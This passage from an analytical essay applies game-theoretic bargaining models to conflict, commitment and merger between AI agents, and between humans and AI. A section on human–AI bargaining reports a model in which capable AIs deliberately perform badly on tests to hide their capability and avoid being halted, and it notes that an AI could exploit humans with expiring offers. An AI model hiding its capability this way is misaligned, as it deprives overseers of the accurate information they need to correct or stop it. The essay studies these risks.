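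Fearon presents these cases as a preliminary assessment. States seem to agree quickly on short-lived matters, such as a joint intervention in currency markets, and to leave territorial disputes open for decades, as Russia and Japan have done over the Kuril Islands. But discount rates are hard to measure, and case studies of serious negotiations miss the talks that never started because nobody expected a deal to hold. Complexity and domestic politics also slow negotiations. AIs might handle complexity much better and have no voters to satisfy, so the length of trade rounds is weak evidence of how long AIs would negotiate.

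### One draw or twenty-five

Even if one negotiation wastes no more than many, its result is less predictable. Suppose that mistakes and luck move an agent's share away from what it would get with full information, and that this error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors follow a bell curve and the fair share is 50%, the agent has about a 16% chance of ending up with less than 40%. Over 25 independent rounds of equal size, the standard deviation of its average share is

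0.1 / √25 = 0.02

and an average below 40% becomes extremely unlikely.

Errors in successive rounds are unlikely to be independent, though. An agent that underestimates its own military strength this year will probably do so next year, and one that loses an early round may have fewer resources to bargain with later. If the correlation between any two rounds is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.072, and more rounds would not bring it below 0.071.

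How much this matters depends on the agent's attitude to risk. With square-root utilities, an agent facing the single draw would give up only about half a percentage point of the resource to guarantee its fair share, and an AI whose utility equals its share would give up nothing. By this measure, continual bargaining gives such agents little protection, and losing even 1% of their resources to conflict each year would soon outweigh that benefit.

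The single draw is riskier if the error is in the weight rather than the share. For two agents with square-root utilities and roughly equal weights, an error in the weight produces an error about twice as large in the share. With linear utilities and no lottery, even a small error can decide who gets the whole resource. An agent that needs some minimum to achieve anything would also have good reason to avoid a single draw.

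### Do high stakes make people refuse?

People may also react to high stakes in ways that these models leave out. Economists often study refusal with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Many people reject low offers, even though both players then get nothing.

In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested whether people still reject unfair offers when the sums are very large. They ran the game in eight villages in Meghalaya, in northeast India, with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, equivalent to 1.6 to 1,600 hours of work. To make sure responders received unfair offers, the experimenters told proposers that the rational choice was the lowest possible positive offer, as *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* explains. Almost all the offers were below 30% of the stake.

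As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller percentage, and responders became less likely to reject a given percentage. At the highest stake, only one of 24 responders rejected the offer. But at the second-highest stake, worth about a month's income, responders still rejected more than a quarter of the offers, according to the summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015).

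One rejection in 24 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. Other experiments, mostly with smaller stakes, have given mixed results. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, conclude that the research has no clear common finding. They suggest that high stakes may have opposing effects. A proposer with more to lose may offer a larger share to avoid rejection, while a responder who would have to give up a large sum to punish an unfair offer may accept a smaller one.

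The Indian experiment is some evidence against the idea that high stakes by themselves make people walk away. It is better evidence about humans who have to approve a merger than about the AIs, because a responder who rejects money is usually punishing unfairness. An AI that cared only about paperclips would accept any positive offer in this game, at any stake. The game also leaves out most of what makes Fearon's negotiations last so long. The responder cannot make a counteroffer or wait for a better offer, and neither player has military strength to conceal.

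### Disclosure and simulated wars

AIs might be able to avoid a standoff by proving how strong they are. If each could easily verify the other's claims, the strongest type of agent would reveal its strength to get better terms. Silence would then suggest weakness, so the next strongest type would reveal its strength too, and so on.

This fails when the proof would itself do damage, for example by exposing a weakness or a secret weapon. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that the AIs could make copies of themselves to inspect each other and report back only what the originals need to reach a bargain. An agent could also disclose a secret on condition that the other commits not to use it. Clifton cites a result that agents able to make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning one where no other outcome would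 be better for both sides.

The commenter who suggested building a joint AI under shared supervision also proposed that two AIs on the brink of war could fight in only 1% of the universe, or in a simulation, and commit to accepting the result. In the earlier example, war leaves 36% of the resource to A and 16% to B, and destroys the other 48%. The same fight over only 1% of the resource would destroy less than 0.5% of the total.

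If a small war decides everything, however, both agents would have a reason to pour in almost any amount of resources from outside the battlefield, so they would need to agree on limits and enforce them. They would also be staking everything on one battle, so even an agent with a 60% chance of winning would have a 40% chance of losing everything.

A simulation can reduce this luck. The agents could simulate the war 1,000 times and divide the resource according to how often each side won. Each side's share would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of its chance of winning in the simulation. But more runs cannot correct a mistake in the simulation. If it omits B's secret weapon, all 1,000 runs will favor A too much.

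B therefore has to reveal the weapon to something that A also trusts. One critic of the proposal argued that a neutral arbiter would need to control all the relevant resources to prevent cheating, so the AIs would practically have to merge before they could bargain. Clifton's copies might make this unnecessary if the agents can confine them and check that they are faithful.

Clifton gives several reasons why capable AIs might still fail to do any of this. AIs may become able to start destructive wars before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. An AI that takes time to become more transparent might fall behind its rivals. Finding out how willing a very complex civilization is to fight may require simulations that need a lot of compute, and there may be no sure way to check that it has disclosed everything. The first two problems are most serious early on, which is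 a reason to delay a permanent settlement until the agents can verify each other's claims.

### Commitments made too early

Better disclosure does not help if each agent has already bound itself to an extreme demand. An agent that visibly commits to accepting nothing below 70% leaves its rival to choose between 30% and conflict. Each side therefore gains by committing first, which creates what Clifton and others call the commitment races problem. Agents that commit before they know what the other has done may make incompatible demands.

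Suppose two agents each decide in secret whether to stay flexible or commit to demanding 70% of a resource. If both stay flexible, they split it equally. If only one commits, it gets 70% and the other gets 30%. If both commit, they fight, and each ends up with 20%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability two-thirds, so they fight 44% of the time. Each expects about 37% of the resource, although both could have had half.

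In this model, multiplying all the payoffs by a thousand leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a fight is no more likely, but the loss from one is a thousand times as large.

Groups of three contestants on a television game show faced a similar problem when they had to agree on how to divide a large jackpot into unequal shares. In *Standing United or Falling Divided?* (2015), van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues found that contestants who announced they would not back down did well relative to the others, but took home no more money in absolute terms and harmed the other players. A contestant can easily retract such an announcement, but an AI that had rewritten its own code to refuse any offer below its demand might be unable to back down even when it saw that its rival had done the same.

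Clifton suggests that agents attach a fallback to their commitments. If their demands clash, they try to resolve the clash through a second bargaining process, and if that fails, through a third. In the example, suppose the fallback gave each agent 45% after a clash instead of 20%. Both would then always commit, because committing would be the better choice whatever the other did. They would always clash, but each would get 45% instead of an expected 37%.

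The agents would still have to agree on the fallback, and they could make incompatible commitments about that too. Clifton also warns that making commitments more credible could embolden agents to make threats, which could increase the losses from conflict. Staying separate only partly protects them. Two agents that clash over one year's trade can try again the next year, but either could commit to making the same extreme demand in every future deal.

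## Shifting power as a reason to settle early

Waiting until the agents can verify each other's claims is dangerous if one of them is growing stronger, because it will be able to demand better terms later and its rival can foresee this. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that a declining state may attack for this reason while it still has the advantage, even if both sides agree on all the facts and would prefer some peaceful division. The rising state would like to promise restraint, but once it is stronger it will have a reason to break the promise.

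Suppose A and B have to divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A would win a war now with probability 0.7, but by the second period its chance will have fallen to 0.2. A war now decides both periods and costs each side 0.2. A war in the second period decides only that period and costs each side 0.1. By fighting now, A expects

0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2

and B expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4.

If they keep the peace, they will bargain over the second prize when A is weak. A could then get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so if B makes the last offer, it will offer A 0.1. To make up for this, B can give A at most the whole first prize. That brings A's total to 1.1, which is less than 1.2, so A attacks.

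If B could bind itself to give A 65% of both prizes, A would get 1.3 and B would get 0.7. Both sides would prefer any binding share for A between 60% and 80% to war. B's freedom to ask for more later therefore harms B as well as A.

Disclosure and simulated wars would not help here, because A and B already agree about who would win and when. In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, so the problem can arise even if A expects no attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. American leaders did not expect Iraq to invade the United States, but they did not want it to control enough oil to gain leverage over the American economy.

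The outcome depends partly on who makes the last offer. If A makes it, A could demand 0.3 of the second prize, because B could get only 0.7 by fighting. A's total could then reach 1.3, so A would prefer peace. If they instead split the savings from avoiding the second war equally, A would get 0.2 of the second prize and be indifferent between war and peace.

The outcome also depends on how far A declines. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, it could count on at least 0.3 of the second prize. B could then keep the peace without a binding promise by giving A 90% of the first prize. Continual bargaining can cope with a shift of this size because B compensates A in advance for B's later advantage. It fails when A would need more than B can give now. In the original example B is short by 0.1, so a loan of slightly more than that would prevent the war, provided the lender could make B repay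 it. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that access to capital markets or help from a third party can ease the problem in this way.

### How large the shift has to be

Fearon's own model has endless periods. Let p₁ be the rising side's chance of winning a war in the first period, p₂ its chance in every later period, and c the declining side's cost of fighting. After the shift, the rising side offers only just enough to prevent a war. The declining side then fights at the start whenever

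δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is the discount factor. With p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.7 and c = 0.2, this happens whenever δ is above 0.5. As the two sides become more patient, the right-hand side approaches zero, so even a small lasting increase in the rival's power is enough to cause a war. The declining side pays c only once, but the worse terms would last forever.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reaches a less alarming result by assuming that war destroys a fraction d of all present and future resources. Very patient agents then fight only if the rising side's chance of winning increases by more than

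d / (1 − d)

If war destroys 20% of everything, the chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no increase is large enough. In the earlier examples, war left 36% of the resource to A and 16% to B and destroyed the other 48%, so A's chance of winning would have to fall by more than 92 points. If the winner takes everything that survives, A's chance starts at only about 69%, so it cannot fall that far.

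Agents that expect a very destructive war therefore have less need to settle early to avoid a preventive attack. The danger is greatest when one side could defeat the other with little destruction. If an AI could disable its rival in an attack that destroyed only 2% of all resources, a shift in power of just over two percentage points would be enough to motivate a preventive attack.

Under a more general test in Powell (2006), bargaining is sure to break down if the rising side's payoff from war grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting now. In the two-period example, B's payoff from war rises by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.7, while a war now would waste 0.4. War is therefore not certain, which fits the finding that A would keep the peace if it made the last offer. If A's chance of winning fell below 0.1, B's payoff would grow by more than 0.4,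 and A would attack no matter which side made the last offer.

It is harder to say whether real shifts in power exceed the savings from peace. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Taylor was judging the leaders' motives, not measuring whether the shifts were that large. In the later survey, Powell concedes that the condition seems to require a very large shift. A side that is falling behind can also offset part of its decline by spending more on arms.

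The survey cites long civil wars as a reason to take commitment problems seriously. A quarter of civil wars last at least ten years, and by then the fighters usually know each other's strength well, so private information poorly explains why the wars continue. Powell still calls the emphasis on commitment a research "bet" based on limited evidence.

AIs might meet the condition more easily than states do, because an AI that can redesign itself or copy itself onto new chips could gain power much faster than a state can through economic growth. A similar worry applies to states racing to build such systems. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

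### First strikes and concessions

Power can also shift within a single round if attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first but only 0.4 if B did, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. A will hold off only if it gets at least 0.6 of the prize, and B only if it gets at least 0.5, so no division can satisfy both. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, because an agent that makes an offer instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

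Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. In 1914 European leaders had extreme beliefs about the value of striking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same military technology. Fearon thinks these advantages are more likely to make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer divisions that both sides would accept. Two AIs that could disable each other's computers without warning might gain more by striking first than the armies of 1914 could, and might have less time to negotiate.

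A concession can itself shift power if it hands over something useful for fighting. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six Day War. An AI might similarly concede a chip factory. It would then have less to bargain with next time, and might have to give up another.

This need not lead to war. In Fearon's 1996 model, a weakening state makes a series of small concessions and never fights, as long as each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. Powell shows that sufficiently patient states will fight over a concession, such as a mountain pass, that causes a jump in the other side's strength. Merging AIs that planned to transfer their resources to a successor in stages would have the same reason to avoid any stage that suddenly left one of them much weaker than the other.

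### War as a way to stop arming

So far, A has attacked because peace would make it weaker. War can also be tempting when peace would leave the balance of power unchanged, because the winner no longer has to arm against the loser. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed this in 2000 in a model with a limited number of periods. Peace lets the two sides share what is available today without destroying any of it, but they give up the chance of a lasting advantage. The more the future matters to them, the more that advantage is worth and the more likely war becomes.

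McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, developed a version with endless periods. Two groups compete for an output of Y per period. They can agree on how to divide it, but they cannot make an enforceable agreement to disarm, so between them they spend r on arms in every period of peace. If they fight, they destroy part of one period's output. The winner then receives all later output and never has to arm again. Peace is possible only if

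output destroyed by war ≥ δr / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is today's value of all future spending on arms.

For example, let Y be 1, let each group spend 0.05 per period on arms, and let a war destroy 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.8, their combined future arms spending is worth 0.4 today, so the groups keep the peace. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 0.9, and they fight. Patience therefore encourages war here, although it discourages cheating in repeated trade, because the groups' future concern is mainly the expense of guarding against a rival, which a victory removes.

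Patience also makes the groups arm more heavily when they can choose how much to spend. If half of the current output would survive a war, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles what they spend on arms.

This model can strengthen the case for merging. McBride and Skaperdas show that separate agents may fight in order to save on arms, so agents that refuse to merge may end up at war rather than in a lasting armed peace. With a discount factor of 0.9, armed peace wastes 0.9 and war wastes 0.6. A merger that made arms unnecessary would avoid both losses.

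The result depends on how final a victory is. In McBride and Skaperdas's basic model, which is about civil wars in poor countries, the loser can never challenge the winner again. If the paperclip AI defeated the thumbtack AI but still had to arm against a third rival, it would save much less on arms and have less reason to attack. The model also gives no reason to prefer a merger over an enforceable disarmament treaty, which would save just as much on arms.

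### Experiments on the length of the future

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested Fearon's model in a laboratory because discount rates are hard to measure in real wars. Students played in pairs, with a proposer offering a responder a share of a prize worth 1. If the responder rejected the offer, each player paid 0.2 and a lottery decided who would get the whole prize in every period from then on. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70% chance in any later one, so the responder was the declining side.

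After each period, the computer decided at random whether the pair would continue, with a 30% chance of continuing in one treatment and 70% in the other. Each treatment had 36 students, in three sessions of 12. In each session everyone played everyone else once, then did so again. They earned a dollar for every point in one of these two repetitions, chosen at random.

The theory predicts that responders will reject any first-period offer when the chance of continuing is 70%. When the chance is 30%, it predicts that proposers will offer 73% and responders will accept. The table shows how often responders actually rejected first-period offers.

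| First-period offers | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first repetition | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second repetition | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 50%, second repetition | 45% | 61% |
| Offers of at least 70%, second repetition | 35% | 61% |

When the students first played, the length of the future made no difference to the overall rejection rate. Once they had more experience, those who expected a longer future rejected more offers, although the difference across all offers was only marginally significant (p = 0.08, one-sided test). The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 70% (p < 0.01), which had already shown a smaller difference in the first repetition.

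The direction of the effect supports Fearon's model, but the students often departed from it. When the future was long, peace should have been impossible under the model, yet responders accepted more than a third of the offers. When the future was short, proposers should have made acceptable offers, but responders rejected half of the offers they received. Many of these rejections may have been rational, because the average offer in the second repetition was 63%, and a responder offered less than 73% did better, on average, by choosing the lottery.

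Tingley reports that McBride and Skaperdas, in a separate experiment based on a different model, also found that a longer future led to more wasteful outcomes. Tingley's own experiment is further limited as evidence about merging because the players had no way to bind themselves. It provides evidence that the commitment problem affects how people behave, but it does not test whether they would agree on binding terms if they could.

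### When humans are the declining side

A declining side that cannot win a war may have other ways to stop its rival from growing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humans and an increasingly capable AI. In the model, an AI that does not care about humans will leave them better off than they were before AI only if they have enough leverage over it. They have leverage if the AI needs what they supply or if they can harm it when bargaining fails.

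Suppose humans need 20% of all resources to be as well off as before. If the AI could produce 70% of its potential output without them, it would give up as much as 30% of the resources for their cooperation, which is more than they need. If it could produce 90% without them, it would give up at most 10%. Humans could then get the 20% they need only if they could reduce the AI's output by at least another 10% of its potential in a conflict. Mohseni assumes that AIs will become more independent and harder to hurt as they improve, but does not prove it.

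Humans are thus in the position of Fearon's declining state. In Mohseni's Proposition 5, they can keep their present deal by halting the transition to a more capable and independent AI. If they let it continue, they will have to bargain again when the AI is stronger. They therefore halt whenever they expect to get less from the later deal, even if further progress could have benefited both sides.

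Suppose that humans and an AI together produce 10 units a year, of which humans get 6 and the AI gets 4. Further progress would raise the total to 30, but it would also make the AI strong enough to limit humans to 5. Humans therefore halt progress, although both sides would have been better off if it had continued and the AI had taken 20 units and left humans 10. Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit in advance to a later share, humans would halt progress only when no later division could improve on the present deal for both sides.

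Unlike a preventive war, halting destroys nothing that already exists. But the lost future growth may be larger than the damage from many wars. In the example, humans and the AI give up 20 units every year.

An AI that cared enough about humans would not need to promise to share the gains, because they could expect it to do so anyway. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, however, this requires almost perfect alignment, with the AI giving human welfare nearly all the weight in its decisions. Moderate alignment makes wasteful halting more common in that example, because it improves the present deal and so gives humans more to lose by going on.

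Humans would also need to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to perform badly on tests, whether or not it is aligned. Mohseni finds that under some conditions, such as when an AI loses little enough by hiding its capability, all highly capable AIs in the model do this, and humans then can't learn anything about capability from the tests. This is another reason to agree on terms before anyone's decisions depend on detecting the shift.

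Such problems may well be more serious between humans and AI than between states. Mohseni reports that the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote the proposal for AI rights, argued in a 2026 article that both commitment problems and failures of information are unusually likely between humans and AI.

### The terms depend on when the agents make them

Mohseni points out that the sides must still negotiate the terms of a commitment device, meaning anything that makes a promise binding, and that they do so with the bargaining power they have at the time. In the two-period example, A can hope for a binding share of 60% to 80% of both prizes if the sides settle before the shift, but only 10% to 30% of the one remaining prize if they wait until after it. Mohseni therefore advises humans to build such devices while they can still halt the AI's progress. The device must also be able to bind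 an AI that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it.

The rising side has a reason to settle early only if its rival could otherwise harm it. If fighting now reduced A's payoff by 0.6 instead of 0.2, A would expect only 0.8 from a war. B could then avoid war by giving A 0.7 of the first prize and 0.1 of the second, and would gain nothing by binding itself. So the theory does not predict that every rising agent will want a permanent settlement.

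Even when both sides want to settle early, they may not agree before power shifts. The long future that makes the shift dangerous also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, as in Fearon's war of attrition. For example, the balance of power may change after two periods while an agent spends ten waiting for its rival to give in.

### Binding terms without a merger

A merger would remove the source of the problem, because neither agent would keep separate power that could grow. But in the two-period example, much less than a merger would keep A from attacking. If A gets the whole first prize, it only needs an assurance that it will get more than 0.2 of the second. A binding treaty could provide this while letting both agents keep their own goals and resources.

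B could also give away part of its future strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' reasons to attack. If B gave away enough to keep A's later chance of winning above 0.3, A would prefer peace, and the two could go on bargaining without any binding agreement about shares. But B might be unable to transfer what makes it strong. Unlike a state handing over a province, an AI that has found a better way to think cannot easily share it without also making its rival a greater threat.

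If the agents merge, the weights can still change. Under the limited-commitment rule that economists use to study marriage, B's share of the second prize would rise only to the 0.7 it could get by fighting. A would keep 0.3, and with the whole first prize it would have 1.3, which is enough to prevent the war. An early settlement can therefore let the terms follow a shift in power, as long as it stops the rising agent from taking everything the shift would allow.

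This fails if A's later chance of winning is too low. If that chance were 0.05, B could get 0.85 of the second prize by fighting, and the rule would leave A with at most 1.15 in total. A would then attack unless B had bound itself to accept less than it could get by fighting.

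## Irreversibility and the lock-in of an early balance of power

A binding settlement can prevent a war over shifting power, but a permanent one also preserves any mistakes the agents made when they signed it. This gives them a reason to wait until they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar choice about whether to develop a wilderness that nobody can restore afterwards. The benefits of preserving it become clearer with time. They showed that these two conditions strengthen the case for postponing development, even for a risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the average outcome.

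Economists call the extra value of waiting "option value" or, more precisely, "quasi-option value". The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is hard to undo, and the chooser can learn more by waiting.

Suppose B offers A a permanent merger with equal weights. If their goals turn out to be compatible, the merger will be worth 80 units to A, and if they clash, it will be worth 20. A thinks both cases equally likely. Staying separate is worth 45 units either way. A merger now is worth 50 on average, so if A had to decide today, it should accept. But if A will learn within a year whether the goals clash, it can wait and merge only if they don't. It then expects

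0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 45 = 62.5

The option value is therefore 12.5 units, and A should wait if it would lose less than that by delaying. If A could leave the merger without losing anything, it would not need to wait, because it could merge at once and leave if the goals clashed.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that in Arrow and Fisher's case the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If A could find out about the clash only by merging, it would learn nothing by waiting a year and should accept the offer immediately.

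### Bad luck and bad judgment

A judge with the power to void a settlement would have to distinguish a mistake from bad luck, and so must anyone assessing A's decision to merge. A was right to merge if B's offer was about to expire, even if the goals then clashed. But if A could have waited a year, losing 2 units, merging at once was a mistake even if A ended up with 80.

Option value measures what agents lose by ignoring a chance to learn. It is not a reason to avoid every deal that might turn out badly.

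Waiting also helps only if the agents learn something that changes what they should do together, and much of what they learn may affect only who gets more. Suppose two agents with linear utilities could settle today on lottery odds of 60–40 in A's favor. If they wait, news about their military strength will move the odds to either 80–20 or 40–60, with equal probability. A's average odds are still 60%, so neither agent gains from the delay. Agents who dislike risk would be worse off, because they would be trading a known share for an uncertain one.

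### Deals that exist only before anyone has won

Such agents can lose the chance to make a deal by waiting, just as a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Forethought applies this reasoning to a deal between the United States and China over future resources, made while neither knows who would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage would let its holder take nearly all of those resources.

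In Forethought's example, each of two countries controls 10 units of resources today and has an even chance of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. In base 10, winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so the gamble averages 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times that amount.

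Once one country has won, it has no reason to give up half of its resources, so the agents must make this deal before either country wins. Unlike Critch and Russell's bets, the deal does not require the agents to disagree about anything, since both can put the odds at 50%.

Both countries prefer an equal split to the gamble even when the odds are uneven, as long as each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range, the stronger side wants more than half. With a 99% chance of winning, it would insist on at least 91% of the resources.

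The result depends heavily on the agents' attitudes to risk. The table shows the same gamble under the three kinds of utility function from earlier examples.

| Utility | Certain amount as good as an even gamble | Chances of winning at which both accept an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of resources | 100 | 8% to 92% |
| Square root of resources | 2,550 | 30% to 70% |
| Equal to resources | 5,000.5 | None |

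Two AIs that value the trillionth paperclip or thumbtack as much as the first would gain nothing from insuring each other. They would have reason to settle early only to avoid the damage of a conflict, which this gamble leaves out. But such an AI could profit from insuring a rival that dislikes risk. At even odds, it would accept anything above 5,000.5 units, and a rival with logarithmic utility would accept anything above 100. Both would therefore prefer a settlement that gave the first AI 8,000 units and its rival 2,000.

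The insurance argument supports settling the shares early but gives little support to merging. Forethought's two countries remain separate, which Forethought counts as an advantage. If people are unsure which values are right, a future with two different systems is less risky than a future with one. The two systems can also learn from each other and trade.

### How long agents can afford to wait

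Forethought proves that the total gain from a deal shrinks over time on average. Neither side can expect the odds to move in its favor, because each has already taken any predictable change into account. But a move away from 50–50 reduces the total gain by more than an equal move toward 50–50 would increase it.

Option value therefore favors waiting, while insurance favors settling now, and the better choice depends on how quickly one side might pull ahead. Suppose two countries start with even odds and wait a year. The odds are equally likely to shift toward either country, and the two then divide the gain from a deal equally. The table shows how many guaranteed units today would be worth as much to each country as waiting.

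| Odds after a year | Value of waiting to each country |
|---|---|
| 50–50 | 5,000 |
| 60–40 | 4,999 |
| 75–25 | 4,975 |
| 90–10 | 4,587 |
| 99–1 | 2,052 |
| One country has won | 100 |

The countries lose almost nothing by waiting while the race stays close. If they expect odds of 90–10 after a year, they should wait only if what they learn would make each share at least 9% more valuable. If they expect the race to be over by then, what they learn would have to make each share fifty times as valuable.

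This suggests that agents should learn while the race is close and settle before either pulls far ahead. But they have to notice in time when one starts to pull ahead. In Mohseni's model, capable AIs sometimes hide their abilities, so a race that looks close may be nearly over.

Forethought finds that when the odds are already uneven, the stronger side, rather than the weaker, has a reason to delay a deal if the two would divide the gain equally. This is because what the stronger side could get without a deal improves on average as the outcome becomes clearer. The weaker side can still persuade it to settle early by offering it a larger share, so an early deal may favor the stronger side by more than the current odds alone would suggest.

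### Deciding before one is ready

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people will make them before they are wise enough. The law stops children from marrying, taking on debt or signing long-term employment contracts, because they may not appreciate what they are giving up. Similarly, an adult might sell their share of the stars because they cannot imagine needing so much, and later think of many good uses for it.

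In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. People who make such a mistake can sometimes earn the money back by working, but Forethought points out that this may be impossible once AI does most of the work.

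One safeguard would require people to pass a test of understanding before they sign, but agreeing on the test would be hard, and the test would exclude many who wanted to take part. Forethought would begin with a small set of the most promising deals. It considers power-sharing between major countries the most valuable kind of deal and the hardest to achieve.

Humans who joined a merger would face this problem acutely. A paperclip AI may know exactly what it wants, but humans still disagree about their values and revise them. If they had to write down a utility function before the merger, even a generous weight would apply to a function they might later reject. They therefore have more to learn from waiting than the AI does, and the AI can exploit this by offering good terms that expire soon.

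### Whose power the weights record

Harsanyi's planner considers every individual in society, whereas a merger gives weight only to the agents that sign it. Anyone else matters to the successor only as far as a signatory cares about them.

An agent is at a greater disadvantage if the others don't need its agreement than if it is merely weak. Suppose three agents with linear utilities can divide 90 units if all three agree, and otherwise get nothing. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them 30, however weak one of them is in other respects. If two of the agents can divide the 90 units without the third, they can take 45 each and leave it with nothing. People who can neither help nor obstruct a merger are in the same position as the third agent.

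Settling merger weights once puts agents that do not exist yet at a disadvantage. Suppose A and B merge with equal weights, and a year later someone builds C, which would have been as strong as either of them. If C had come a year earlier, it might have received a third of everything. Instead, it faces a successor that controls the resources of both A and B and has had a year to grow. People not yet born have even less influence, because they cannot negotiate at all.

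Forethought argues that early deals improve the prospects of everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. Whether this is true depends on what would happen without the deal. If the United States and China divided all future resources between them, other countries would be no worse off than if one of the two had taken everything, but worse off than if the two had left some resources unclaimed until other countries could bargain for a share.

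Forethought also compares early deals to choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people do not know what position they will have in society. Harsanyi argued that rational people would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility there. The comparison is imperfect, as Forethought acknowledges, because the parties know a good deal about their positions. Two great powers may not know which of them will win, but both know that no small country will. Their uncertainty therefore gives them a reason to protect the loser of their own race, but not anyone outside it.

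A permanent settlement can also reward a side that was ahead only briefly. In the two-period example of a declining agent, A had a 70% chance of winning a war in the first period and would be much weaker in the second. If there were instead 100 periods, each with a prize worth 1, and A were the stronger side in the first but the weaker side in the other 99, a war in the first period would still decide all 100 prizes and cost each side 0.2. A would expect 69.8 from the war and B 29.8, so both would prefer a binding deal only if it gave A between 69.8% and 70.2% of the total.

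The lead is worth this much only because A could use it to win everything in a single war. If a war in the first period decided only that period's prize, B could wait for A's advantage to pass. So agents that want the weights to reflect more than a temporary lead need some protection against a decisive attack before they negotiate.

### Why the terms could last

Political arrangements usually change because rulers die, their successors want something different, or rivals overthrow them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could remove these causes of change. A computer can store a detailed description of a goal and correct any copying errors, so the goal need not drift. AIs that do not age could interpret and pursue it. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by such AIs and gave it the power to defend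 itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

This would be a form of lock-in, meaning that it would be extremely hard or impossible to reverse. The argument covers only whether lock-in is technically feasible, not how likely anyone is to bring it about. But a complete merger comes close to meeting the argument's conditions, because the successor has a definite goal, controls everyone's resources and has no rivals. A weight based on the balance of power in a single year could then stay in force for billions of years.

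### Lebanon's fixed shares

Human societies have sometimes tried to fix each group's share of power permanently or indefinitely. When Lebanon became independent in 1943, its Christian and Muslim leaders agreed to the National Pact, which gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five for Muslims and reserved the presidency for Maronite Christians.

The ratio came from a 1932 census. Country Studies notes that the census included Christians who had emigrated, and the Carnegie Endowment (2015) says it is widely regarded as biased toward Christians, whom the French colonial authorities favored. The Muslim population then grew, but the government never officially updated the figures. According to Country Studies, the leaders had meant the pact to be temporary and hoped that religion would become less important in politics.

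Many observers blame the civil war that began in 1975 on the failure to agree on a new formula, though other conflicts also contributed, including a dispute over the Palestinians in Lebanon. The ratio gave the growing side a grievance and the other side a reason to avoid a new census.

UN Peacemaker's *Taif Accords* (2024) reproduces in full the 1989 agreement that ended the war. The agreement enlarged parliament to 108 seats and divided them equally between Christians and Muslims. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord* records that parliament approved the change in August 1990 and the president signed it a month later. The Christian share of seats fell from 54.5% to 50%. This small shift took 46 years and a civil war, although the agreement also transferred executive power from the president to the cabinet.

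The new terms were provisional too. The equal split was to last until parliament passed an election law without religious quotas. The agreement made abolishing political sectarianism a fundamental national objective but set no date. Christians and Muslims still each hold half the seats in parliament, which now has 128. Temporary terms can easily become permanent when they continue by default and ending them requires the votes of people who benefit from them.

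### Permanent seats on the Security Council

The UN Charter of 1945 gave permanent seats on the Security Council to five of the countries that had won the Second World War. The seats now belong to the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom and China, and each can veto the council's decisions. The other ten members serve two-year terms. Africa has three of these temporary seats and no permanent one.

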